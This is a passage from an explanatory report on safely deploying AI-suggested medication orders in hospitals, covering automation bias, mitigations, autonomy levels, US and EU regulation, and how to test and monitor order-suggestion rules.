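It is also uncertain whether trust in an allergy rule would make doctors careless about doses. Lyell and colleagues did not tell the students which kinds of error the alerts covered, so the students could not know which errors they had to catch without an alert. A hospital can tell its clinicians, for example with a line under the list that reads "checked for allergies and interactions, not for dose". This precaution is simple, but we can only guess at its effect on vigilance.

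### Showing the evidence

Showing the software's reasons beside each suggestion could help if clinicians miss errors because checking takes effort, but reasons can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. In a study by Festor and colleagues, doctors paid no more attention to the AI's explanations when the dose was unsafe than when it was safe.

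Ashoo suggests that explanations may help so little because checking them thoroughly takes time. A doctor can quickly confirm that a cited source exists, but confirming that the model interpreted it correctly takes longer, and deciding whether the conclusion suits a particular patient can mean redoing most of the reasoning.

Telling doctors which suggestions to doubt may work better than explaining every suggestion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Its advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each case. The researchers based the ratings on the average from three language models of different families.

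Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The lights also depend on the rating models to detect the error. If those models make the same mistake as the first model, a green light could make a doctor more confident in a wrong order.

### Asking for the doctor's own choice first

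A doctor who has already chosen a treatment can compare the suggestion with that choice, which may partly explain the good results in intensive care. Festor and colleagues cannot confirm this, because every doctor in their experiment chose a dose before seeing the AI's. Choosing first also does not fully protect against wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment by Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners chose drugs for a series of cases, then saw advice from decision support. Some changed a correct choice to a wrong one when the advice was wrong.

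Software that captures spoken orders already has this safeguard, because the doctor decides before speaking. For inferred orders, a hospital could add it by withholding them until the doctor has entered an initial set of orders. This should also help with omissions, since the doctor would think through the whole plan before seeing a list that may be incomplete. It would be slower, though, and doctors might find it irritating to enter orders that the software had already prepared.

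### Putting effort in the right place

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. They were less likely to correct an error when correcting it took extra effort. The task was not clinical, but order entry can easily create the same problem, for example when accepting a suggested dose takes one click and changing it takes five.

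For high-risk drugs, a hospital could make accepting a suggestion slower than rejecting it. Many patients with arthritis take methotrexate weekly, for example, and taking it daily can kill them. The software could leave the frequency blank so that the doctor has to enter "weekly" instead of approving the model's suggestion.

The best clinical evidence for friction comes from the near hard stop at the University of Pennsylvania, which changed prescribing but delayed treatment for some patients. If every suggestion had friction, clinicians would probably get used to clicking through it, so a hospital should limit it to a short list of drugs whose misuse can kill or seriously injure patients.

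### Training and warnings

Training is the easiest remedy to introduce, but the results so far are discouraging. Lyell and colleagues report little success from earlier attempts, mostly outside medicine, to teach people about automation bias, let them experience the software's failures, or prompt them to verify its output. In some experiments, people looked at all the information they needed and still accepted the wrong answer. Similarly, the students were told to double-check but still missed most of the dangerous drugs when the alerts failed.

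All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed the 20-hour course, so the course did not fully protect them from faulty advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. Teaching clinicians the particular mistakes their software makes, such as confusing tablets with injections, seems more promising than general warnings about AI, but it also needs testing.

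### A second check by a pharmacist

A pharmacist can catch a drug order that the doctor should not have signed, but there is little direct evidence on how well pharmacists review AI-suggested orders. The closest experiment, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, 2025), covers a later step. In it, 30 American pharmacists had to compare images of filled medicine bottles with reference images and reject any bottle that contained the wrong pills.

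Without AI advice, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of the wrong fills. Correct AI advice raised this to 91.8%, or to 96.1% when the display also showed how certain the AI was. When the AI approved a wrong fill, the pharmacists still rejected it 76.7% of the time without the certainty display and 83.3% with it.

There is only limited evidence that the certainty display is a useful safeguard, because each pharmacist saw just two bad fills that the AI had approved. With 15 pharmacists in each group, the percentages correspond to 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. False alarms had a clearer effect. When the AI told pharmacists to reject a correct fill, they accepted the fill 81.2% of the time without the certainty display and 86.2% with it, compared with 94.6% when working alone.

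These pharmacists were matching pills to pictures, which takes a few seconds and needs no knowledge of the patient. Reviewing an order takes more judgment but gives the pharmacist more ways to find an error. If pharmacists caught half of the four unsafe drug orders that clinicians signed in the first calculation, two would remain. Pharmacists are most likely to catch these orders if they use information that the doctor and the rules lacked, for example by asking the patient about allergies before dispensing the drug.

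## When must a clinician confirm each order, and when may software act alone?

Confirming every order takes clinicians' time and catches only some of the wrong ones. A hospital could require confirmation only for orders where a mistake would do serious harm, and let software place the others within limits that clinicians have agreed in advance. Hospitals already do something similar with standing orders, such as a protocol that lets nurses give flu vaccines without a doctor's signature for each patient.

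### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides clinical AI into five levels. The table gives illustrative examples of these levels, using a potassium test for the heart failure patient starting furosemide.

| Level | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the last potassium result |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests that the doctor consider a test |
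| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Drafts the order and places it once the doctor approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Orders the test itself, within limits set in advance |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Decides when to test again and changes the plan as results arrive |

A level applies to one task and action in a particular workflow, so the same product could order potassium tests at A3 but suggest furosemide at A2.

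At A2, unlike A1, the software prepares orders that are ready to carry out. A clinician must authorise each one before its release, and the authorisation must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The draft orders in Oracle's and Epic's products belong at A2. "Informed" is probably the hardest condition to meet. A doctor who signs eight orders with one click has explicitly authorised them all, but may not know that one is for an injection instead of tablets.

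At A3, the software acts without a clinician authorising that case at the time. Liu and Liu propose two records for this. An "automation scope of practice" sets out what the software may do and under which conditions, and an "autonomy safety case" links that authority to evidence from the site where the software is used and to the remaining risks. For the potassium test, the scope might cover adults starting furosemide who have had no test in the past week. If the laboratory connection failed, the software could not tell whether a recent test existed, so it should go back to drafting the order for a doctor.

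The scale is a proposal, and its worked examples do not show that delegated action is safe. Liu and Liu consider greater autonomy optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks. They also call for independent research on whether different people assign the same level to the same system.

### The FDA's four criteria

Whether a clinician must sign an order is a separate question from whether the FDA regulates the software that suggested it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on January 6 and re-issued on January 29, explains how it interprets the exclusion. This guidance is not binding. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

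1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical measuring equipment. A single potassium result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is not.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct the professional's judgment.
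4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's examples for the third criterion cover most order-entry tools, including order sets for a clinician to choose from, prioritised lists of tests or treatments, formulary guidance, notices about duplicate tests, and reminders to order a hemoglobin A1c for patients with diabetes. Warnings about drug interactions and allergies also qualify if they draw on current drug labelling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. A ranked list of suggestions with rules applied therefore seems to fit, provided it also meets the other three criteria.

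The FDA still considers that a specific treatment output or directive fails the third criterion. The main change in 2026 is that it does not intend to enforce its device requirements for software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The policy does not cover software that also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

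Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary, describes single-recommendation software as potentially "non-device". Under the FDA's narrower wording, such software can still be a device, but the agency has chosen not to pursue it.

Rules can easily cut a list to one drug. If every other candidate is unsafe for the patient, a vendor could reasonably argue that only one option is clinically appropriate. That argument is much weaker if the other drugs were removed because they are off the formulary or because the screen has room for only one. The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", according to another law firm's analysis, Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026).

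### Reviewing the basis for a suggestion

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how developers built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show the relevant patient facts and any missing information. In one example, software lists treatments for kidney failure, explains how the patient matches the guideline for each, and indicates whether the record lacks any expected information.

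A model's score gives a doctor little to review, so the vendor would also need to show the words that prompted the suggestion, the patient facts and the rules that applied. The FDA advises putting the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the clinician.

The criterion concerns what the software lets a clinician do, so software could meet it even if busy doctors rarely looked at the reasons. The experiments with planted errors suggest that many would not check those reasons closely. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion.

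The 2026 guidance still covers automation bias, but the FDA moved the discussion from the third criterion to the fourth, as Cooley reports. The passage warns that the bias increases when a clinician has to act urgently. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a March presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), repeats the passage. Arnold & Porter and Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) say the FDA removed the discussion, which is true only of the third criterion.

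Urgency can therefore decide whether the FDA regulates a product. The agency holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its suggestions. Suggestions for a routine diabetes appointment could qualify for the exclusion, but software that analyses a patient's record and raises an alarm for sepsis is a device. Cooley calls this concern controversial because physicians make urgent decisions all the time and the FDA cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper on automation bias. The medical experiments since then provide better evidence that the bias exists, but less evidence of how urgency affects it.

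All four criteria are written for software that advises someone. At A3, the software places the order itself, so it would probably fail the third and fourth criteria. Researchers at TUD Dresden University of Technology argue that American and European device rules were designed for narrow, unchanging products under human oversight, according to Today Headline's *Autonomous AI agents outpace medical device regulations, study finds*. They suggest more flexible approval routes for software that acts alone, with monitoring in real use.

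### US rules on transparency and user testing

ONC sets the standards for certified health record systems, which hospitals and clinicians must use to take part in some Medicare programmes. In December 2025, it proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on October 28, removes only 14, revises seven and keeps 39 unchanged, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

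Vendors previously had to supply "source attributes", often called a model card, which describe how an AI tool was developed and tested. From December 28, 2026, certification no longer requires this transparency information or the risk management practices for predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the revision also ends annual review requirements.

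HealthDay reported in May that regulators justified the change partly by saying that few clinicians used the model cards. The American Hospital Association objected that the information was critical to trust and patient safety. Both may be right, because a doctor is unlikely to read about training data during an appointment, but a hospital's pharmacists may need that information before the hospital buys the software.

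The proposal also targeted user testing, in which vendors try their designs on doctors and nurses. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, told HealthDay that a doctor ordering Tylenol may face 30 versions with different doses and purposes. Testing should reveal such problems before a patient gets the wrong version. Leigh Burchell of the vendor Altera Digital Health understood the proposal to mean that companies would still have to run the tests but would not have to report the results.

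It is less clear whether the final rule kept this requirement. Legal 500's opening summary lists quality management and accessible design among the criteria that ONC kept, but not "safety-enhanced design", which covers user testing. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor for its test results instead of relying on certification. The rule also ends the submission of plans for "real world testing", a separate requirement about whether certified functions work in practice.

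Vendors still have some reasons to document their AI. The FDA recommends that they provide much of the same information if they want their software to stay outside device regulation, and National Law Review points to possible duties under customer contracts and anti-discrimination law. A hospital could write the old requirements into its contract, although a small clinic would have less power to insist on them.

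### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers to design each high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. AI in a medical device is high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess the device, as it generally does for software that informs treatment decisions. A product that the FDA doesn't regulate could therefore be high-risk in Europe.

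The Act does not require a person to approve every output, so it does not automatically rule out A3. For a low-risk test, a hospital could meet the duty in other ways, such as monitoring the software and being able to stop it. The oversight duty was originally due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028, so hospitals and suppliers need to check which date is in force.

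### Comparing rules with pharmacists

The best direct evidence for automation concerns the pharmacist's check. Ojha, Anderson and colleagues compared fixed rules with pharmacists at Mayo Clinic hospitals over several days in April 2022 in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*. The study covered ten common drugs, including acetaminophen, ondansetron and potassium chloride. The rules checked each order's dose, route and frequency against the patient's allergies, laboratory results and other drugs. The rules ran in the background, so pharmacists could not see the results and the hospitals stayed within pharmacy regulations.

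| | Pharmacist approved | Pharmacist changed, rejected or stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules passed | 7,388 | 105 | 7,493 |
| Rules failed | 5,745 | 166 | 5,911 |
| Total | 13,133 | 271 | 13,404 |

Pharmacists approved 98.6% of the orders that the rules passed, but they also approved 98.0% of all orders, so software that passed everything would have agreed with them almost as often. Problem orders made up 2.0% of all orders, 1.4% of those that passed the rules and 2.8% of those that failed, so the rules also did little to direct pharmacists to the problems.

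The 105 disagreements were mostly minor. Pharmacists had changed the schedule of 51 orders, and another 19 were duplicates where the rules and the pharmacist each kept a different copy. Ojha and colleagues found no significant safety concerns among the 105. The median check took ten seconds. At that rate, checking the 7,493 orders that passed would have taken pharmacists about 21 hours.

The study therefore supports automating a second check on some routine drugs. A clinician had already chosen and signed every order, so the study does not show that software could choose the drugs. It also treated the pharmacists' decisions as correct, so it could not detect errors that both the pharmacists and the rules missed.

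*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division of work, in which AI acts alone on some cases and supports clinicians on the rest. How well this works depends largely on whether the software can recognise the cases it should hand over. For software that follows fixed rules, an unknown result is a good reason to hand the case to a clinician.

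### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes some higher-risk drug groups, such as painkillers and ADHD medicines. The plan, which corresponds to A3, has doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software may renew drugs in that class by itself.

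A renewal is a sensible place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, so the software does not have to work out whether "Lasix" means tablets or an injection. It must still detect changes, such as worsening kidney function or a new drug from another clinic, which the record may not show.

Reviewing 250 renewals would reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

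The American Medical Association supports this gradual approach in principle. Under its October 2026 framework, AI should gain clinical authority through evidence and keep it through continued performance, according to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Reviews should be stricter where failure would do more harm. The framework is not binding, and hospitals must still decide how much evidence each kind of order requires.

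### Reviewing a list before anyone uses it

Clinicians can also review AI suggestions when they design an order set, before a patient needs it. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which maintains 1,496 order sets. The system used five AI agents built on GPT-4o. One critiqued the order set, two retrieved medical evidence, one checked drug classes and availability, and the last wrote the suggestions.

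The system made 735 suggestions for 71 order sets. Three physicians rated 96 of them and judged 54% highly accurate but only 19% highly useful. They found no hallucinations, though 11% of the suggestions were redundant. One physician reviewed the remaining 639 and also found 19% useful. Of the 62 order sets in that review, 52 had at least one useful suggestion.

One suggestion was to add apixaban, a blood thinner, as an option after knee replacement. The team requested this change to the order set. If the hospital accepts a change like this, every later patient can benefit, and a clinician still chooses and signs each order.

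This kind of review suits AI because no patient is waiting and experts can look up the evidence before they decide. The AI costs $0.29 to $0.58 per order set, or less than $900 for all 1,496, and the experts' time would cost far more. If it kept making suggestions at the same rate, the system would produce about 15,000 for the whole collection, and four-fifths of them would not be useful. A second model, which Liu and colleagues adjusted to match physicians' preferences, could remove 29% of the suggestions while keeping 92% of the useful ones.

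Reviewing rules at design time could also support A3. A committee could approve a rule that orders a potassium test after furosemide, so a doctor wouldn't have to approve each test. But the committee considers only a typical patient, so it has to anticipate the exceptions.

### Rare exceptions

An order that is right for nearly everyone can be dangerous for a few patients. In the Pennsylvania trial, a rule meant to protect patients left one critically ill patient without a preventive antibiotic. Software that acts alone could make the opposite mistake by giving a usually suitable drug to a patient who should not have it.

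Whether confirmation is worthwhile depends on how serious the error would be. Suppose 1% of orders of a certain kind are wrong, clinicians catch half of those, and each confirmation takes ten seconds. Clinicians would then spend about 33 minutes checking 200 orders to stop one wrong one. That is a lot of time to prevent an unnecessary A1c test, but very little to prevent a patient from taking methotrexate every day instead of every week.

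The safest candidates for A3 are therefore cheap, low-risk tests that depend on a few facts in the record and that staff can cancel before anyone carries them out. A potassium test after a new furosemide prescription fits this description reasonably well. New drugs generally do not, even if the model is usually right, because a routine prescription can cause an emergency if the patient has an unrecorded allergy. Orders the software infers from a hint should also need confirmation, since nobody has decided that the patient needs them.

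### Who is responsible for a mistake?

At A2, the signature makes the clinician responsible for the order, even for software faults they could not reasonably have found. A University of York white paper warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who bear all legal responsibility for AI-influenced decisions, according to Today Headline's *AI's perceived burden hinders health care adoption, study finds*. The paper calls for reform of product liability law. Clinicians in the underlying research preferred AI that highlighted relevant information, such as a risk score, without recommending a treatment.

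At A3, no clinician signs the individual order, so the hospital and vendor need to agree in advance who is accountable for it. Kallur reports that the American Medical Association's framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under it, the vendor would be accountable for a model update that confused tablets with injections, and the hospital for a mistyped kidney-function limit in its own rule. A doctor who heard about an allergy and ignored it would still be responsible. The framework has no legal force, so courts may divide the blame differently.

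Liability can also distort the choice between the two levels. A vendor may prefer A2 because a doctor's signature moves some of the legal risk to the doctor, even when the doctor has little chance of catching an error. Removing a pointless confirmation could make responsibility clearer, but only if the hospital or vendor accepts that responsibility.

### When a safe rule becomes outdated

A rule that was safe when a committee approved it may become unsafe. Liu and colleagues point out that new drugs appear, existing drugs gain new uses and hospitals reorganise their procedures, so order sets fall behind the evidence. The limits on an A3 order can also become outdated. If the laboratory replaces a test or a guideline changes, the software may keep placing the old order for every patient.

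Confirmation provides some warning of this, because the hospital can investigate when doctors start to reject a suggestion they used to accept. At A3 there are no rejections to count, so the first sign of trouble may be a cancelled test, a query from the laboratory or an injured patient. Liu and Liu's proposal to downgrade or suspend the software when conditions change depends on someone noticing the change. Each A3 rule should therefore have a named owner and an expiry date, after which orders under the rule need a clinician's confirmation until the owner renews it.

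## How should a hospital test and monitor the system?

An expiry date makes someone review a rule at fixed intervals, but the rule can break between reviews. Hospitals therefore have to test the software before doctors use it and keep checking it afterwards. Singh and colleagues encourage hospitals to monitor acceptance rates, near misses and alert fatigue, and to give staff a way to report problems.

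### From invented patients to wider use

A hospital can introduce the software in four stages. Each stage can reveal faults that the earlier ones miss.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | Staff run invented cases with known hazards | Missing, wrong or disconnected rules | Hazards nobody thought of |
| Silent run | The software processes real visits, but doctors do not see its suggestions | Unsafe suggestions, wrongful vetoes and gaps in live data | How doctors respond |
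| Limited launch | A few clinicians see the suggestions | Delays, confusing screens and careless acceptance | Rare failures |
| Wider use | Most clinicians see the suggestions | Rare failures and problems in other specialties | What doctors would have ordered without the software |

*Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) recommends silent trials, in which doctors don't see the system's suggestions, for measuring local performance, choosing risk thresholds and testing how the software fits into daily work. A silent trial could show, for example, that laboratory results reach the rules an hour late. The hospital can also fairly compare the suggestions with the orders doctors sign, because the suggestions cannot have influenced those orders. Pharmacists still need to review a sample of the signed orders, since some may be wrong. If they find a dangerous one, they need a quick way to reach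 the doctor.

*Limited launch.* In early 2025, the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health introduced AI Consult, which shows clinicians red, yellow or green alerts during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that one group of clinicians saw the alerts while the software ran silently for the others. Penda could then compare the two groups on visits where an alert appeared or would have appeared. By watching clinicians at work, staff also found that slow systems were delaying the feedback, which earlier testing had missed.

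Choosing at random which clinicians see the suggestions makes the comparison fairer. A small team can do this. *Clinical deployment environments* (Harris, Bonnici and colleagues, 2022) cites one at NYU Langone that ran ten randomised trials in one year.

For limited launches, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends careful monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance. A hospital might agree to stop the launch if even one drug that a rule should have vetoed appears on a doctor's screen. Without such an agreement, a team that has spent a year on the software may justify continuing despite the failure.

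The number of users can grow very quickly when a hospital expands access to a system. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, studied a tool at Duke University Health System that searches and summarises patient records. When Duke opened the tool to the whole health system, the number of first-time users rose from 2.9 to 61 a day. If the use of order suggestions grew 21-fold, a fault that appeared once a month in the pilot could appear 21 times a month. Adding one department at a time would give the hospital a chance to catch the fault earlier.

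### The Leapfrog test

American hospitals can already test order entry with a standard set of simulated patients. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit founded by large employers and other purchasers of health care, has run this test for more than a decade. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024.

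Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) describes a test with eight categories. The hospital enters 10 to 14 invented patients into its live record system, with details such as age, weight, diagnoses and laboratory results. A prescriber then enters the test orders and notes any advice that appears. The score is the number of orders that triggered the correct advice, divided by the number the hospital was able to enter.

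| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate combinations | Two similar sedatives, clonazepam and lorazepam |
| Excessive dosing | Ten times the safe dose of digoxin, a heart drug |
| Drug route | Hydroxyzine into a vein |
| Drug and diagnosis | A non-selective beta-blocker for a patient with asthma |
| Drug and age | Diazepam for a patient over 65 |
| Drug and laboratory result | Nitrofurantoin in severe kidney failure |
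| Drug monitoring | Warfarin, which should prompt a clotting test |
| Excessive alerts | Hydrochlorothiazide with captopril, which should not trigger a warning |

To meet the standard, a hospital's system must warn prescribers about at least 60% of the common, serious errors in the test. Prescribers must also enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders through a system with error checking. Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) keeps both thresholds. In 2025, 90% of hospitals met the standard, up from 66% in 2018, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026).

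A hospital can therefore meet the standard even if its system misses four in ten of the dangerous orders. Recent scores average about 75%, but Co and colleagues report that hospitals still do worse on advanced checks, such as adjusting doses for poor kidney function.

Local settings greatly affect the score. Co and colleagues ran a 2018 version of the test on Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals using the same database that year averaged 65.7%, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. For drugs that were unsuitable because of a patient's diagnosis, Medi-Span scored 100% and the hospitals averaged 36.1%. The choice of health record vendor explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

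Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and hospitals may have good reasons to switch off some of its alerts. Even so, a vendor's test results are a poor guide to how its rules will perform after a hospital changes the settings.

### Adapting the test to AI suggestions

The Leapfrog test starts when a prescriber enters an order, so it does not show what an AI would have suggested. A hospital can adapt it by checking three things for each dangerous order.

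1. *Does the AI propose it?* Staff write a short consultation that could lead to the order. For nitrofurantoin, the invented patient has severe kidney failure and describes a urinary infection. They repeat the case with different wording.
2. *Does the filter remove it?* If the model did not propose nitrofurantoin, staff add it to the candidate list by hand. Otherwise they have not tested the rule at all.
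3. *Does the signing check still fire?* A prescriber searches for nitrofurantoin, selects it and notes whether a warning appears.

| Filter | Signing check | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the order | Fires | Both safeguards work in this case |
| Removes the order | Silent | A doctor who searches for the drug gets no warning |
| Keeps the order | Fires | The patient depends on a type of warning that doctors usually override |
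| Keeps the order | Silent | Only the doctor and the pharmacist can stop it |

The second result is easy to overlook because the list of suggestions looks safe. The first question matters too, because if a new version of the model proposes dangerous drugs twice as often, the filter may still remove them all in testing, but any gap in the rules will let more of them through.

The hospital also needs test cases where the filter should do nothing. A filter that removed every drug would pass every test involving a dangerous drug, so staff should also check that hydrochlorothiazide stays on the list for a patient taking captopril. Cases in the monitoring category test for omissions, such as a missing clotting test when the doctor starts warfarin.

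Hospitals have to write their own allergy test cases because Leapfrog dropped allergy orders from its test. It did so because hospitals consistently did well on them, but an AI filter may use different rules from the check at signing. The cases should include awkward records, such as an allergy to "X-ray dye" typed as free text.

Leapfrog's advice on hard stops can help a hospital choose which vetoes to test first. Its examples include giving the cancer drug vincristine into the spine and combining the migraine drug sumatriptan with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, a type of antidepressant. For warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the combination in the Pennsylvania trial, Leapfrog recommends a warning but not a hard stop.

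### What 300 successful tests can show

Suppose staff try 300 dangerous orders and the filter removes every one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The filter could therefore still fail about 1% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

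| Independent tests without a failure | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the model proposes 2,000 orders a month that the rules should veto, a 1% failure rate would put 20 of them on doctors' screens. One failure in the 300 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

These figures apply only if the tests are independent and resemble real cases. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same inputs, so testing amoxicillin 300 times on one allergic patient provides no more evidence than testing it once. The cases need to vary in the drug, the wording of the allergy and the age of the laboratory results. Even then, simulated patients tend to have tidier records than real ones, so a random sample from the silent run gives a better estimate of the failure rate. Simulated patients are more useful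 for finding which rules are broken.

### What to measure in live use

Once doctors are using the software, the hospital can track six measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes per rule | Vetoes by each rule per 1,000 visits | A sudden fall or rise |
| Wrongful vetoes | Share of sampled vetoes that pharmacists judge unnecessary | Doctors often search for the vetoed drug and order it |
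| Unsafe suggestions shown | Share of sampled suggestions that reviewers judge unsafe | Any hazard that a rule should have caught |
| Acceptance | Share of displayed suggestions that doctors sign, with and without edits | A sharp change after an update |
| Later cancellation | Share of accepted orders that staff cancel or correct within a day | More cancellations than for orders doctors write themselves |
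| Near misses | Errors that someone catches before they reach the patient | The same error in several departments |

Identifying wrongful vetoes and unsafe suggestions requires expert review, because the software's logs do not show whether a decision was right. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a physician panel did this kind of review for clinics in Kenya. A hospital could review a random sample each month and add cases involving the highest-risk drugs. It should calculate error rates from the random sample alone, since the added cases would make the software look more dangerous than it is.

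Averages can hide a problem that affects only some patients. Singh and colleagues recommend checking for differences in performance. For example, the hospital could compare the measures for patients who need an interpreter with those for patients who don't.

A hospital can easily lose the record of a near miss. In a pilot trial of warnings about blood thinners, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, researchers found that the health record did not keep the original order when a warning led the clinician to change it. They therefore could not document the prescribing error or confirm that the warning had fired correctly. If a doctor corrects a suggested 80 milligrams of furosemide to 40, the hospital should keep both versions, because otherwise the log will show only the correct order.

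### Why a high acceptance rate does not show safety

Becker's Hospital Review reported that staff at Providence, a 51-hospital system, accepted 84% of AI drafts in the first week. The figure comes from an executive's LinkedIn post and covers documentation and billing-related tasks, not clinical orders.

A hospital would still learn little about safety from an 84% acceptance rate for orders. Suppose the software makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 20 are unsafe. The acceptance rate would be 84% whether doctors accepted 840 safe suggestions and none of the unsafe ones, or 820 safe suggestions and all 20 unsafe ones.

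A rise in the share of suggestions that doctors accept may mean that the suggestions have improved or that doctors have stopped checking them. A fall may mean that the suggestions are worse or that doctors have become more careful. To tell which, the hospital needs to know how often doctors accept suggestions that reviewers judge unsafe. Unsafe suggestions may be too rare in daily work to measure this reliably, so a simulation with planted errors could help.

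### Rules that stop working without notice

In February 2013, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital was demonstrating a reminder to check thyroid function in patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, for at least a year. The reminder did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital had changed its internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, but nobody had updated the reminder's rule. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that 9,774 reminders failed to appear.

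The fault was hard to see because patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code and still triggered reminders. The number of reminders fell gradually as new patients replaced those with the old code.

The researchers then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts fired and found another fault. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had been broken for 850 days. Someone had apparently added conditions about sex and smoking by accident and left their values blank, so the rule could never be true. The hospital's change log had no record of the edit. The researchers estimated that 176,708 reminders were missing, though one child could account for several.

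A rule can also fail when a system it depends on fails. After a server restart, the service that sorted drugs into classes stopped classifying any drugs as antiplatelets, the class that includes aspirin. The software then recommended antiplatelets for heart patients who were already taking them. Users complained almost immediately, but the hospital needed several weeks to find and fix the cause. If the service made the same error with penicillins, a veto on that class would stop working.

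Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction. Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of them, while only nine had found any through ongoing testing. The sample was small and not representative, but it suggests that hospitals rely heavily on users to report malfunctions.

Faulty vetoes are particularly hard for doctors to notice. A doctor is unlikely to complain about a safe drug that a veto wrongly removed, because the drug never appeared. If a veto stops working, the dangerous drug it should have blocked looks like any other suggestion.

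Automatic tests can find some of these failures sooner. Every night, the software could run a fixed set of invented patients and alert the rule's owner if a veto fails or a safe order disappears. The set should include newly entered drugs with current codes, because an old test patient with code 40 would not have revealed the amiodarone fault. Charts of vetoes per rule can help reveal failures that the test patients do not cover.

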